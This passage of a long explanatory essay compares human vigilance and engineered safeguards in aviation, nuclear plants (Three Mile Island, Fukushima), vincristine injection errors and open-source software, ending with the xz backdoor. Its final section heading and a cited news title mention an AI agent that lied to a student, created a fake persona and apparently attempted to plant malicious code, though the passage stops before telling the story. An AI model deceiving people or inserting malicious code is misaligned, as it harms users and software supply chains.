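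The trials without a delay tested whether the aircraft could glide to an airport, but not whether a surprised crew could have known that in time. Boeing's simulator tests for the MAX had a related weakness because they left out the alarms.

Sullenberger also had much more to work with than Haynes, including flight controls that still responded. Early on he started the auxiliary power unit in the tail, before reaching that step in the checklist, which preserved electrical power for the computer protections that stop an A320 from stalling. The aircraft happened to carry slides that doubled as rafts, which the route did not require, and ferries reached it within minutes. The crew's judgement was excellent, but the difference in deaths between the two flights reflects the aircraft and the surroundings more than the captains.

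### How often pilots put things right

Famous rescues are a biased sample, and a better estimate of what pilots contribute would include ordinary flights. Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA attempted one in 2019. They started from about 244 million airline departures worldwide between 2007 and 2016, and 388 accidents. They took 80% as the share of accidents involving human error, which gives about 310. From an earlier study by the FAA and industry they took the finding that pilots deal with a malfunction on 20% of normal flights, or about 48.8 million flights. Dividing the two gives

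48,800,000 / 310 ≈ 157,000.

For each accident to which human error contributed, on this estimate, there were about 157,000 flights on which pilots successfully managed a malfunction.

The estimate is weakest in what it counts as managing a malfunction. Most malfunctions are minor, and many would have done no harm if the pilots had ignored them or an automatic backup had taken over, so the estimate does not mean that pilots prevent 157,000 accidents for each one they help to cause. The 80% is a conventional figure for a loosely defined category, since investigators often find a design fault behind the pilot's error. The 20% comes from a different set of flights.

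The number is more useful as a threshold. Suppose that a fraction x of those 48.8 million malfunctions would have become accidents without a pilot, and that none of the 310 accidents would have happened without one. Pilots then prevent more accidents than they cause if

48,800,000 · x > 310,

which means that x must exceed about 1 in 157,000. If 1 malfunction in 10,000 would have ended in an accident, pilots prevented about 4,880 accidents in the decade, or roughly 16 for each one they contributed to. If it was 1 in a million, they prevented about 49 and did more harm than good. The first value seems more plausible for present airliners, which engineers designed on the assumption that a crew would respond, but Holbrook's data cannot show it. Nor would either value hold for an aircraft designed to fly without pilots.

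### Flying with one pilot fewer

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has examined what would happen if an airliner had one pilot at the controls instead of two. Under the more modest of two proposals, one pilot would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Under the more radical one, a single pilot would fly the whole trip. In results EASA published in 2025, researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that even the modest version would be as safe, with current cockpits, as flying with two pilots at the controls.

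Their reasons give some idea of what the second pilot does. A lone pilot has nobody to catch his mistakes, and may become drowsy without anyone noticing. If he falls ill, the aircraft has to detect it and wake his colleague, who will be groggy for some time and won't know what has been happening. He also leaves the controls unattended when he goes to the toilet. Most of the second pilot's value lies in being awake, informed and close by, which doesn't call for exceptional ability.

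EASA's finding puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove the second pilot. It does not measure how many accidents a second pilot prevents, and failing to demonstrate equal safety does not prove that flying without one is more dangerous. Better automation might eventually enable those proposing the change to demonstrate equal safety, for instance by monitoring the remaining pilot's alertness and flying the aircraft safely until help arrives.

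Flight 232 suggests that emergencies needing an immediate response would be hardest for a pilot whose colleague is asleep in a bunk. The aircraft was cruising with three people in the cockpit when the engine failed, and it was already rolling when Haynes reduced the left engine's thrust. A sleeping colleague would have been no help with that, but could have been useful later, as the instructor was when he came forward 13 minutes into the emergency.

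## Nuclear power: the Fukushima crews and reactors that need no operator action

Designers of nuclear reactors have increasingly tried to give operators hours or days in which they need do nothing, whereas an airliner's crew may have only seconds to respond when something breaks. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania helps explain why, because the operators there would have done better to leave the emergency pumps alone.

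### Three Mile Island

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. Unless water carries this decay heat away, the fuel overheats and can melt. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system and then stuck open, so water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed.

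Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut their flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They had learned to keep the water at a set level in a tank called the pressuriser, and they feared that the whole system was filling up. Much of the fuel then sat above the water for long periods and was severely damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the reactor core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had not reduced the flow.

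In the earlier calculation about discretion, this counts towards w, the chance that somebody spoils a working safeguard. The operators had poor information about the state of the plant. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind.

Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious happened. As with the Lion Air flight that landed safely, the good outcome made a dangerous fault easy to overlook. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer wrote in an internal memo that at full power, fuel damage would have been possible,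 "perhaps probable". An official at the NRC and an engineer at another utility also recognised the danger, but nobody warned the companies that ran the plants.

The plant's physical barriers worked much better than its control room. The commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while about 7.5 million stayed inside the reactor's cooling system.

### Time in which nobody has to act

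A grace period is the time after an accident begins during which the safety case does not rely on operator action, so automatic equipment or natural processes must keep the reactor safe. At Salem, where the owner assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling, a grace period of several hours would have made the dispute over how quickly they could act irrelevant.

How much the extra time is worth depends on why a crew is confused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty instrument permanently misleads 2% of crews, and that half of the remaining crews who are still puzzled work out the problem in each further half hour. Then

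chance of no diagnosis after t hours = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5^(2t).

That is 51% after half an hour, 8% after two hours and 2.1% after five. Waiting longer hardly helps, because the remaining crews are the ones with the misleading instrument. They need a better instrument or somebody who looks at the plant differently.

A grace period also does not stop people from interfering. The pumps at Three Mile Island could have protected the core without help, so the operators already had time in which they could safely have left them alone, but they intervened because they thought they had to.

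### Fukushima Daini

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami hit two of the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) nuclear plants on Japan's Pacific coast. Staff at Fukushima Daini brought all four reactors to a cold, stable state within four days. At Fukushima Daiichi, about 10 kilometres away, three reactors melted down.

The running reactors at both plants shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. Daini had four external power lines. According to *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini*, one was already out of service for maintenance and the earthquake disabled two more, leaving one working line. Naohiro Masuda, the plant's superintendent, reports in *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011 and Emergency Response* (2014) that 10 of the 12 main emergency switchboards still worked. He also reports that each of the four reactors still had a pump driven by the reactor's own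 steam and another system that could supply water.

However, the tsunami had flooded the buildings by the shore and left only Unit 3 with a working set of pumps to carry heat to the sea. The staff could keep water in the other three reactors, but the heat stayed inside the plant, so they had to restore the sea cooling before too much heat built up.

They surveyed the damage around midnight, in the dark and under continuing tsunami alerts, and decided to repair one of the two cooling systems at each damaged reactor. A military cargo plane brought replacement motors from Toshiba, and trucks brought more from another TEPCO plant. On 13 March about 200 people laid 9 kilometres of temporary cable within a day, connecting the pumps to generator trucks and to power panels that had stayed dry. Masuda says such a job usually takes 20 people more than a month. Even if a month means only 20 working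 days, the staff did over 400 person-days of work in about 200, so they worked at least twice as fast as usual.

The repaired system at Unit 1 began removing heat at 01:24 on 14 March, about 58 hours after the tsunami. All four reactors were in cold shutdown by 07:15 the next day.

### Fukushima Daiichi

The earthquake cut off all of Daiichi's outside power. The tsunami then flooded generators, switchboards and batteries, and Units 1 and 2 lost both AC power and battery (DC) power. Their control rooms went dark and the instruments stopped working. The National Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014), an American scientific review, describes operators reading emergency procedures by torchlight and finding that the procedures relied on working instruments and controls. Staff scavenged batteries from vehicles to get a few gauges working again.

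Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pump. Steam from the reactor rose into an isolation condenser, a set of pipes running through a tank of cold water, where it turned back into water and ran down to the reactor. Valves could close this loop if a pipe broke and let radioactive steam escape. The circuit that detected broken pipes also signalled all four valves to close if it lost power. Engineers call this logic fail-safe because it protects against a broken pipe, but here no pipe had broken and the reactor had no other cooling, so closing the valves cut off its last protection. The two valves inside the sealed containment around the reactor mattered most, because nobody could reach them to open them by hand.

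The National Research Council's account of the following hours shows how little time the crew had.

| Time | Unit 1 |
|---|---|
| 15:37 to 15:46, 11 March | AC power fails, then DC power |
| About 17:10 | Masao Yoshida, the site superintendent, orders preparations to pump in water through the fire-protection pipes |
| 18:18 | With some DC power back, operators open two condenser valves and see steam |
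| 18:25 | They close one of these valves again without telling the emergency centre |
| About 18:30 | They become convinced that the condenser is not working |
| About 18:50 | Fuel damage begins, on TEPCO's estimate |
| 20:50 | A diesel fire pump is ready, but the pressure in the reactor is too high for it |
| 23:50 | Staff in the emergency centre fully understand that the condenser has failed |
| 05:46, 12 March | Fire engines begin to inject fresh water |

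The operators reached the right diagnosis about 20 minutes before the fuel began to fail, but the emergency centre took more than five hours longer to reach it. The 10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) traced part of this delay to the control room, where staff were leaning towards the right answer but never passed it on as their shared view. When the operators asked for batteries to open the valves that would lower the reactor's pressure, the person who took the request did not realise how urgent it was.

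The accident procedures did not include Yoshida's idea of using fire engines, and it was unclear who in the emergency centre should carry it out. Preparations began only at dawn. The Japan Times' *Water from fire trucks didn't reach Fukushima No. 1 reactor cores* (2013) reports that TEPCO later found the engines had pumped several times as much water as the three damaged reactors needed, but some of it flowed into pipes that did not lead to the cores. Workers could not shut the valves to those pipes because the radiation was too high.

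Operators also had to release gas from Unit 1's containment before the pressure burst it. The valves were designed for remote control, so operators worked out from drawings how to open them by hand, and three teams of two prepared to enter the dark building. Supervisors and older workers went and refused to let younger volunteers join them. The first team finished its task, but radiation forced the other two back. By the time staff had found a compressor to open a valve remotely, the pressure was almost twice the design value. About an hour later, hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded, injuring five workers and disrupting preparations to restore water and power.

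Units 2 and 3 lasted longer. Unit 2's steam-driven pump ran for about 70 hours, although nobody could control it. Unit 3's operators switched off unnecessary equipment to conserve its batteries, which lasted about a day and a half. They also ran a pump in an unusual mode that avoided repeated starts and stops, an approach the National Research Council called creative. They then shut that pump down before another source of water was ready, and no water entered the reactor for more than six hours. All three reactors eventually melted down.

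### Leadership or equipment?

Popular accounts tend to credit Masuda. Catholic University (2023) introduced a lecture by him as the story of how he "averted a similar disaster". *The Crisis Response at the Other FUKUSHIMA* (Nakanishi, 2022) credited Daini's survival partly to how its staff made sense of events and to a climate in which they felt able to speak up. Masuda did organise the work well. His emergency centre displayed each reactor's condition for everyone to see, and he sent experienced people to the control rooms to handle communication so that operators could concentrate on the reactors.

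Daiichi itself offers a useful comparison, because Yoshida was responsible for all six of its reactors.

| | Daini, all four units | Daiichi, Units 1 to 3 | Daiichi, Units 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the earthquake | Running | Running | Shut down for inspection |
| Outside power afterwards | One line | None | None |
| Power on site | Most main switchboards working | No AC; only Unit 3 kept its batteries | One air-cooled diesel generator |
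| Result | Cold shutdown | Meltdown | No meltdown |

The generator at Unit 6 survived because it stood above the flood and did not need seawater for cooling. Staff connected it to Unit 5 overnight. With some power available, the superintendent was able to save both reactors, but he lost three others that had almost none. The comparison is imperfect because Units 5 and 6 also had less decay heat to remove.

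It is hard to see what better leadership could have achieved at Unit 1. Its fuel began to fail about five hours before Masuda's staff surveyed the damage at Daini, so a repair on Daini's schedule would have started too late. Reopening the valves inside the containment also required power that the crew did not have.

Decisions had more time to affect the outcome at Daiichi Units 2 and 3. *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, from the Japanese government's Investigation Committee, accepted that outside power had made the work at Daini easier and less stressful, but still judged Daiichi's response inappropriate. Staff at Daini checked that the next source of water worked before they gave up the previous one, and they monitored the temperature and pressure in the chamber that absorbed the reactor's steam. Nobody took those measurements at Daiichi Unit 2 until 14 March, although staff could have done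 so earlier with batteries. A TEPCO employee told the committee that the preparations at Daini were "the very natural thing to do".

Equipment therefore explains most of the difference at Unit 1, and probably a large part of it at Units 2 and 3. Daini's staff did better than the crews at Units 2 and 3 mostly through ordinary practices that a company can teach everyone, such as testing a pump before relying on it. The inquiry could not establish whether faster work would have prevented the explosions at Units 1 and 3. Workers at Daiichi showed courage by volunteering to enter areas with high radiation, and many received doses well above the permitted limit.

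### How a reactor can cool itself

Passive safety means removing heat by natural processes such as gravity and evaporation, without pumps, outside power or commands from operators. The AP1000, an American reactor from Westinghouse, uses several of these processes in turn. If it loses all power while its pipes are intact, the sequence is roughly as follows:

1. The control rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction, which leaves the decay heat.
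2. Valves open a path to a heat exchanger inside a large tank of water above the core. Losing power opens these valves, whereas it closed the ones at Daiichi Unit 1.
3. Hot water rises from the core to the heat exchanger because it is less dense than cold water. It gives up its heat to the tank, becomes denser and sinks back to the core. This movement is called natural circulation.
4. The water in the tank eventually boils. Its steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment, and the water drains back towards the tank.
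5. More water flows down the outside of the containment from a tank on the roof. It evaporates and carries the heat into the air.

If a pipe breaks instead, other valves lower the pressure in stages until stored water can drain into the core. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP600 Standard Design* describes the same arrangement in the AP1000's smaller predecessor, which uses passive systems to inject water, remove decay heat and cool the containment.

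The pressure that drives natural circulation is approximately

(density of cold water − density of hot water) × gravity × height.

For example, a density difference of 50 kilograms per cubic metre over a height of 10 metres gives a driving pressure of 50 × 9.8 × 10 = 4,900 pascals, about a twentieth of atmospheric pressure and much less than a pump can produce. Passive systems therefore need wide, clear pipes, and a pocket of gas that a pump would sweep away might stop the flow.

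The amount of stored water sets the length of the grace period. Take a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, and suppose that its decay heat averages 0.5% of that, or 15 megawatts, over three days. Boiling away a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.26 megajoules, so the reactor needs

15 × 259,200 / 2.26 ≈ 1,720,000 kilograms,

or about 1,700 tonnes of water. A tank can hold that. Since decay heat falls with time, doubling the grace period would take less than twice as much.

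For the AP1000 the period is 72 hours. The NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems* says that passive systems should work for that long without operator action or outside help, after which pumps may have to refill the tanks or take over the cooling. The AP1000 design document, which the NRC quotes, claims that the reactor can stay safely shut down for 72 hours without operators or ordinary power from inside or outside the plant. That is about 380 times as long as the 11.3 minutes at Salem. The NRC has also certified a smaller passive reactor from NuScale. The company's analysis of the accidents that designers planned for does not rely on any operator action.

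### Spare tyres and self-reliant reactors

Engineers and regulators drew two lessons from Fukushima and from designs like these. One was to prepare people better for accidents that nobody has analysed. INPO, the American nuclear industry's safety institute, concluded from what happened at both Fukushima plants that operators must prepare for events beyond those the designers planned for (INPO, 2012). American plants adopted a programme called FLEX, under which staff keep portable pumps and generators ready to connect in an emergency.

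Daini's managers likewise stored spare motors and cables, put fire engines on high ground and fitted terminals for generator trucks, so that nobody would have to lay so much cable again. They also formed four teams to replace motors, repair pumps, connect cables and clear debris. Each team has three or four groups of seven or eight people and trains once or twice a month, so roughly 84 to 128 people practise work that their colleagues improvised in 2011. Masuda compared the approach to carrying a spare tyre and knowing how to fit it, instead of trying to build a car that never has a flat.

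A safety case could credit this work on the same terms as at Salem, but the evidence would have to include crews delayed by debris or radiation. Having plenty of water for the fire engines was not enough at Daiichi.

The other lesson was to design reactors that depend less on operators. American law now recognises such reactors in a set of rules called 10 CFR Part 53. A 2019 law required the NRC to write rules for advanced reactors by the end of 2027, and Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that it finished more than a year early. The NRC published the rules on 30 March 2026, effective 29 April, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). The NRC's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10* (2026) lists a further change to Part 53, effective 15 May.

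Part 53 links the licensing of operators to how much the plant depends on them. Owners of some reactors may use "generally licensed" operators, who work under a common licence and so have less need for a plant-specific one. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that this option is for plants that do not rely on people to carry out core safety functions. The reasoning is sound for actions that the safety analysis counts on operators to take, but after Three Mile Island the NRC should also confirm that operators' mistakes cannot defeat the reactor's safeguards.

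### What passive systems assume

Passive systems also fail, as Daiichi Unit 1 showed. TEPCO (2012) listed the unit's isolation condenser as a passive cooling system. It used gravity, but it also depended on valves, and the valves depended on a circuit whose designers had not foreseen the effect of this particular loss of power. The engineers who had judged the loss of all hydraulics on a DC-10 impossible had similarly missed a shared weakness.

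The AP1000's valves open when they lose power, which removes this fault but doesn't show that the designers have found every other one. The analysis assumes that tanks are full, pipes are clear and the containment is intact. NRC reviewers also questioned what was meant by the claim that one of the reactor's heat exchangers could operate for an "indefinite" time.

If one of these assumptions fails, somebody must act, and Bainbridge's argument about lost practice applies even more strongly to staff who have never had to cool the reactor themselves. Fewer people may also be available. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, a secondary summary of Part 53, says the rule allows smaller crews and remote operation. An owner who saves money on staff in normal times must still get trained people and equipment to the site before the grace period ends, perhaps over roads that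 an earthquake has blocked.

Even so, 72 hours of passive cooling would have changed what the Daiichi crews could achieve. Outside power did not return for nine days, so they would still have needed portable pumps. But they were injecting water into Unit 1 with fire engines about 15 hours after the earthquake. That was far too late for Unit 1, but a reactor that could cool itself for three days would not have needed the water for another 57 hours, provided that the tsunami had left its passive systems intact. The crews would have needed gauges that worked without the plant's power supply to check whether those systems were intact.

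## Vincristine injections: vigilance and redesign against the same error

The AP1000's designers could plan for three days in which operators don't need to act. Hospitals have less room for that, because many treatments depend on what one doctor or nurse does in a few seconds. Vincristine, a drug for leukaemia and other cancers, is a well-documented example. Staff inject it into a vein to stop cancer cells dividing. If they inject it into the fluid around the spinal cord instead, it destroys nervous tissue outwards from the injection site, and the patient nearly always dies.

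The mistake is easy to make because many of these patients also need other drugs injected into the spine, and for decades both kinds came in syringes that fitted the same needles. The first known case was in 1968. Noble and Donaldson, in *The quest to eliminate intrathecal vincristine errors*, count 58 cases in almost 40 years and assume that several more went unreported.

### The afternoon in Nottingham

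Wayne Jowett, an 18-year-old who had largely recovered from leukaemia, came to Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham for treatment on 4 January 2001. The hospital had several safeguards against this very mistake. Brian Toft, an accident investigator, wrote the Department of Health's *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen’s Medical Centre* (2001), and Reason (2004) drew on its findings in *Beyond the organisational accident*.

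| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| The treatment plan put the spinal drug and vincristine on different days | Nurses had taken to having both brought to the ward on one day, to save patients a second visit |
| The pharmacy had to pack and send the two drugs separately | Both syringes arrived in one clear bag |
| The vincristine syringe carried a printed warning against spinal use | A label partly covered the warning |
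| A registrar, a more senior trainee, had to supervise spinal injections | The registrar had been in the job for three days |
| The syringes had caps of different colours | They were similar in size, held colourless liquids and fitted the same spinal needle |

Several of these failures began as attempts to help. Jowett often missed appointments and was unlikely to come twice, and the pharmacists sent drugs together because they did not want to be accused of compromising care. These adjustments disabled the hospital's existing safeguards, although Reason counts everyday adjustments among a system's safeguards.

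Jowett arrived late in the afternoon, when the ward sister was about to go home. A junior doctor with two months' experience in the specialty wanted practice at spinal injections and asked the registrar to supervise. He did not know that a consultant had told the registrar to spend his first two weeks observing, or what vincristine does in the spine. The registrar assumed that the junior doctor knew the patient and the procedure, and that both drugs in the bag were for the spine. The nurse who gave him the bag had checked the patient's name on the syringes and assumed the doctors would check the rest.

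The registrar read out the name, drug and dose from the syringes, but not the route. When he handed over the second one, the junior doctor asked, "vincristine intrathecally?", meaning into the spinal fluid. The registrar missed the significance of the question, and the injection went ahead. Staff discovered the mistake very soon and tried to treat it, but Jowett died just over three weeks later.

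The scrub nurse who stopped a heart operation over a missing swab knew from her count that something was wrong. The junior doctor in Nottingham also noticed something odd, but he lacked the knowledge to insist on an answer. Prosecutors later charged the registrar with manslaughter. Yet 14 similar events had occurred in Britain since 1985, and Reason argued that when different people keep making the same mistake, the cause is the situation rather than their carelessness.

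### Reason's three buckets

Reason didn't think better organisational safeguards would be enough. Hospitals will never find every gap in them, and the next two junior doctors will probably be no more experienced than these two. Nurses and junior doctors have little power to redesign a hospital, but he thought they could learn to recognise a dangerous situation and, if possible, get out of it.

Reason took encouragement from a study of 21 surgical teams performing a difficult heart operation on newborns. The operations averaged seven errors or problems each, and the teams with the best results compensated well for theirs. But these were mostly very experienced surgeons. Reason's claim that mental skills transfer to juniors more easily than technical ones is plausible, but the study did not test it.

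In his method, staff imagine three buckets that fill with risk factors. The first is the self, which includes tiredness and inexperience. The second is the context, such as interruptions or missing colleagues. The third is the task, since some steps are more prone to error than others. Staff score each bucket from 1 to 3, and a total between 6 and 9 should put them on alert.

Reason listed the warning signs in Nottingham but didn't score them. The two sets of scores below are one plausible attempt, based first on how the registrar might have judged the situation and then on how somebody who knew about vincristine would have.

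| Bucket | The situation | Registrar | Informed colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Three days in the job, little experience of chemotherapy, instructions only to observe | 3 | 3 |
| Context | Quiet ward, but no senior doctor at hand and a patient who arrived unexpectedly | 2 | 3 |
| Task | Two similar syringes that fit the same needle, one of them lethal in the spine | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | 6 | 9 |

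The registrar's total score reaches the alarm level even though he sees nothing wrong with the task. The method's best feature is that he could have used it to recognise that he was out of his depth without knowing anything about vincristine. He could then have asked the temporary consultant, who was working in his office, or delayed the injection until somebody had checked it, though with a delay there was some risk that Jowett would not come back.

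The method's weakness is false alarms. Of the 27 possible combinations of scores, 17 total 6 or more, including a 2 in every bucket. A doctor who stopped each time might be unable to get through the shift's work. In *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, Reason suggested graded responses, from proceeding with caution for low scores to avoiding the task "if feasible" for high ones. Under that scheme, a 6 means being very wary, which might have led the registrar to reread the label or might have made no difference.

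In 2005 Britain's National Patient Safety Agency began to build foresight training around the buckets, initially for nurses. Groups discussed written stories and videos, sorted the risk factors into the three buckets and predicted what would happen next. The nurses' feedback was mostly very positive, although some said that stopping to think went against a culture of "ploughing on". Reason reported no figures on whether trained nurses harmed fewer patients. NHS Education for Scotland's *Three buckets model* has since adapted the questions as an exercise for nurses, midwives and allied health professionals.

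Reason expected the skill to fade unless managers kept it in use. He admired an Australian mining company whose supervisors asked workers every day when they had last stopped to think about a risk, passed the answers to weekly management meetings and told workers what came of them. Hospital staff need to report risks to management in a similar way because working around a problem can hide it. Reason cites a study of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, who used a quick local fix for 93% of the problems the researchers observed. A nurse who separates the two syringes every week without reporting the problem protects her own patients, but the pharmacy keeps sending them together.

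### Bags instead of syringes

The simplest engineering solution is to stop putting vincristine in syringes. Instead, the pharmacy dilutes it in a small infusion bag, typically of 25 millilitres for a child or 50 for an adult. According to *Eliminating vincristine administration events* (2017), a safety bulletin from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, that is too much liquid to inject into the spine, and the bag is hard to connect to a spinal needle by accident.

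Giving vincristine from an infusion bag instead of a syringe has modest drawbacks. The American Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2024) answers hospitals' questions about them. One hospital found that 7 millilitres stayed behind in the tubing, which is 14% of an adult's bag and 28% of a child's, but nurses can flush it through with saline. The infusion takes a few minutes longer than an injection. Some staff feared that vincristine would leak from the vein and damage the surrounding tissue. In an Australian study of more than 44,000 doses of vincristine and related drugs, the leakage rate was 0.03% with syringes and 0.04% with bags. There were only about 15 leaks altogether, so the difference could easily be chance.

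A larger syringe is a tempting compromise, but ISMP advises against it because staff have injected vincristine into the spine from large syringes too.

By 2008 the National Patient Safety Agency had found no report of the error where a hospital used bags. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the error is so rare. Suppose that bags made no difference and held a quarter of all doses during a period with ten errors. The probability that all ten would involve syringes is

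0.75^10 ≈ 0.056,

or nearly 6%. The better reason to trust bags is mechanical, since it is much harder to attach one to a spinal needle without noticing.

Even so, hospitals adopted them slowly. In 2001 ISMP's president and colleagues recommended diluting vincristine, but only a quarter of respondents to a 2005 ISMP survey were using bags. In 2012 more than 350 cancer treatment sites in 13 countries took part in another assessment, and *Inadvertent intrathecal vincristine administration causes fatalities* calls their use of three key precautions "disturbingly low". An international survey published in 2015 found that 77% of centres used bags and 31% still used syringes, with some using both. The US Food and Drug Administration removed syringes from the drug's official instructions in 2020, after ISMP and others asked it to. A year later 94% of American hospitals in an ISMP survey reported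 always using bags.

Self-reported figures like that one should be discounted somewhat. In 2004 every British hospital claimed to comply with the national rules on spinal chemotherapy, but an independent review found that only half did.

### Connectors that do not fit

Toft also recommended a spinal needle with a connection that intravenous syringes would not fit. This is also Leveson's remedy for hospital tubing. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* notes that a hospital in Adelaide was already developing a prototype in 2002. But the ordinary fitting, the Luer connector, is on equipment throughout a hospital, and Noble and Donaldson report that manufacturers saw little demand for an alternative. Noble and Donaldson knew of no study comparing the cost of new connectors across a health system with the cost of continued errors.

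An international standard for a spinal connector called NRFit followed in 2016. NHS England's *Resources to support safe transition from the Luer connector to NRFit™* (2017) explains that NRFit does not fit Luer equipment. The connector therefore also protects against the opposite mistake, injecting a spinal drug into a vein, and against mix-ups with drugs other than vincristine.

In January 2024 NHS England's *Transition to NRFit™ connectors for intrathecal and epidural procedures* (2024) told hospitals to finish the change by 31 January 2025, 24 years after Jowett's injection. Hospitals that did not comply could face regulatory action. NHSScotland Assure's *National Patient Safety Alert* (2024) attributes the delay to an incomplete range of devices and fragile supply. Some procedures still lacked the new connectors at the deadline, and NHS England issued advice for them. Haslam and Courtman,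 presidents of two British anaesthetists' societies, recommended precautions for one such procedure, injection at the base of a child's spine, until manufacturers developed suitable equipment.

These delays were not inevitable. Noble and Donaldson mention a report that Japan significantly changed its syringe connectors within a year of a patient's death.

### Deaths before and after

Jowett was the last British patient known to have died from the error when Noble and Donaldson wrote, at least seven years later. Fourteen events in about 15 years is roughly 0.93 a year. If errors had continued independently at that rate, the probability of seven years without one would have been

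e^(−0.93 × 7) ≈ 0.0015,

or about 0.15%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the improvement.

NRFit connectors cannot explain it either, because hospitals did not have them yet. The more likely cause is the national guidance of November 2001. The *CMO Annual Report 2004* describes it as much stricter than anything before it, though Donaldson was England's chief medical officer during these years and was partly judging his own policy. The guidance required a register of staff whom the hospital had certified as competent to give spinal chemotherapy, so a new registrar could no longer become a supervisor merely because nobody else was free. But half the hospitals were still not complying fully in 2004, so the publicity around Jowett's death and the manslaughter charge may also have made staff more careful.

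The American record shows that success can be declared too early. In 1994 the World Health Organization reported that better labels had eliminated the error in the United States since 1991, but another case occurred there in 1995, and others followed. The Joint Commission says that these errors have since become less common in the United States, and it mainly credits the campaign for bags.

In 2007 a Chinese factory contaminated two drugs meant for the spine with vincristine, causing the largest known group of victims. Doctors had picked up the right syringe with the right label, yet 193 patients are thought to have received vincristine, more than three times as many as in all the earlier known cases. Particle.news' *Vincristine Detected in Spinal Fluid After Leukemia Injections* reports a later cluster at a Japanese children's hospital, where three patients had vincristine in their spinal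 fluid but no record of anyone giving it. One died, and investigators were still looking for the cause.

### Working on a half-changed ward

The three remedies stop different failures, and an organisation can introduce some much faster than others.

| | What it can stop | What it misses | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight training | Any danger that staff notice and can step back from | Danger that looks like routine | Quick to start, but needs constant practice |
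| Infusion bags | Confusion between a vincristine syringe and a spinal one | Mix-ups with other drugs | Needs no new invention, but took American hospitals about 20 years |
| NRFit connectors | Attaching any intravenous syringe to a spinal needle, or the reverse | The wrong drug inside a spinal syringe | 24 years in England from recommendation to deadline |

Bags and connectors work well together. A pharmacist could still put vincristine into an NRFit syringe by mistake, but this is less likely in a pharmacy that never puts the drug in syringes. Neither remedy would have stopped the contamination in China.

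A hospital's safety case could take credit for both. Filling a bag is still a human action, but it needs only ordinary skill, and colleagues can check it before the drug leaves the pharmacy. The safety case should not take credit for Reason's buckets, because nobody has shown how often tired and inexperienced staff would stop.

Until the redesign is complete, staff still have to protect patients. The Joint Commission advises hospitals never to send vincristine to a place where staff are giving spinal chemotherapy. In a hospital that has switched to bags, a syringe of vincristine should hardly ever appear, so it is a much clearer warning sign than a bucket score of 6. A nurse who sees one should stop the treatment and call the pharmacy. A false alarm usually delays treatment by an hour or a day. If she is right, she should also report the syringe so that the pharmacy can find out why it filled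 one.

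## Malicious code caught by chance: the xz backdoor and an AI agent's attempt in 2026

A database developer in 2024 and a student in 2026 both came across malicious code, but they saw much weaker signs of danger than a nurse who finds a stray vincristine syringe. Neither was responsible for the software, and what they first saw could easily have had an innocent explanation.

### Who checks open-source software

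Anyone may read, copy and change the source code of open-source software. Developers share much of this code on GitHub, where someone who wants to improve a project can submit a proposed change, called a pull request. A maintainer, who controls the official version, reviews the change and accepts or rejects it. Companies and governments depend on much of this software, but many maintainers are volunteers who review changes in their spare time.

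Security specialists fear supply-chain attacks because an attacker who gets malicious code into a project can reach everyone who installs it. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a syndicated Reuters story, gives two earlier examples. NotPetya paralysed institutions across Ukraine in 2017, and the SolarWinds attack of 2020 let Russian spies into American government networks.

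People who can read open-source code often don't, which weakens the common defence that somebody will spot a problem because so many people can look. The programmer Eric Raymond put that defence as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was in public code for about two years before researchers disclosed it in 2014.

### Half a second in March 2024

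Most versions of Linux include xz, a set of tools for compressing data. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. In 2022 several accounts complained on the project's mailing list that he was too slow and pressed him to share control. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful changes since 2021, and Collin gradually let him edit the code and publish releases. Many people who have studied the messages suspect that the complaints came from fake accounts in the same operation as Jia Tan. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

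In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of xz containing a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins also loaded part of xz. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could have run commands on those machines without logging in.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was trying to measure small differences in speed and needed a machine with little else running. He noticed that the remote-login program was using a surprising amount of processor time, even when the login failed. An attempt that used to take about 0.3 seconds now took about 0.8. He also remembered odd warnings that a memory-checking tool had given during PostgreSQL tests some weeks earlier. He traced the trouble to xz and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first infected release.

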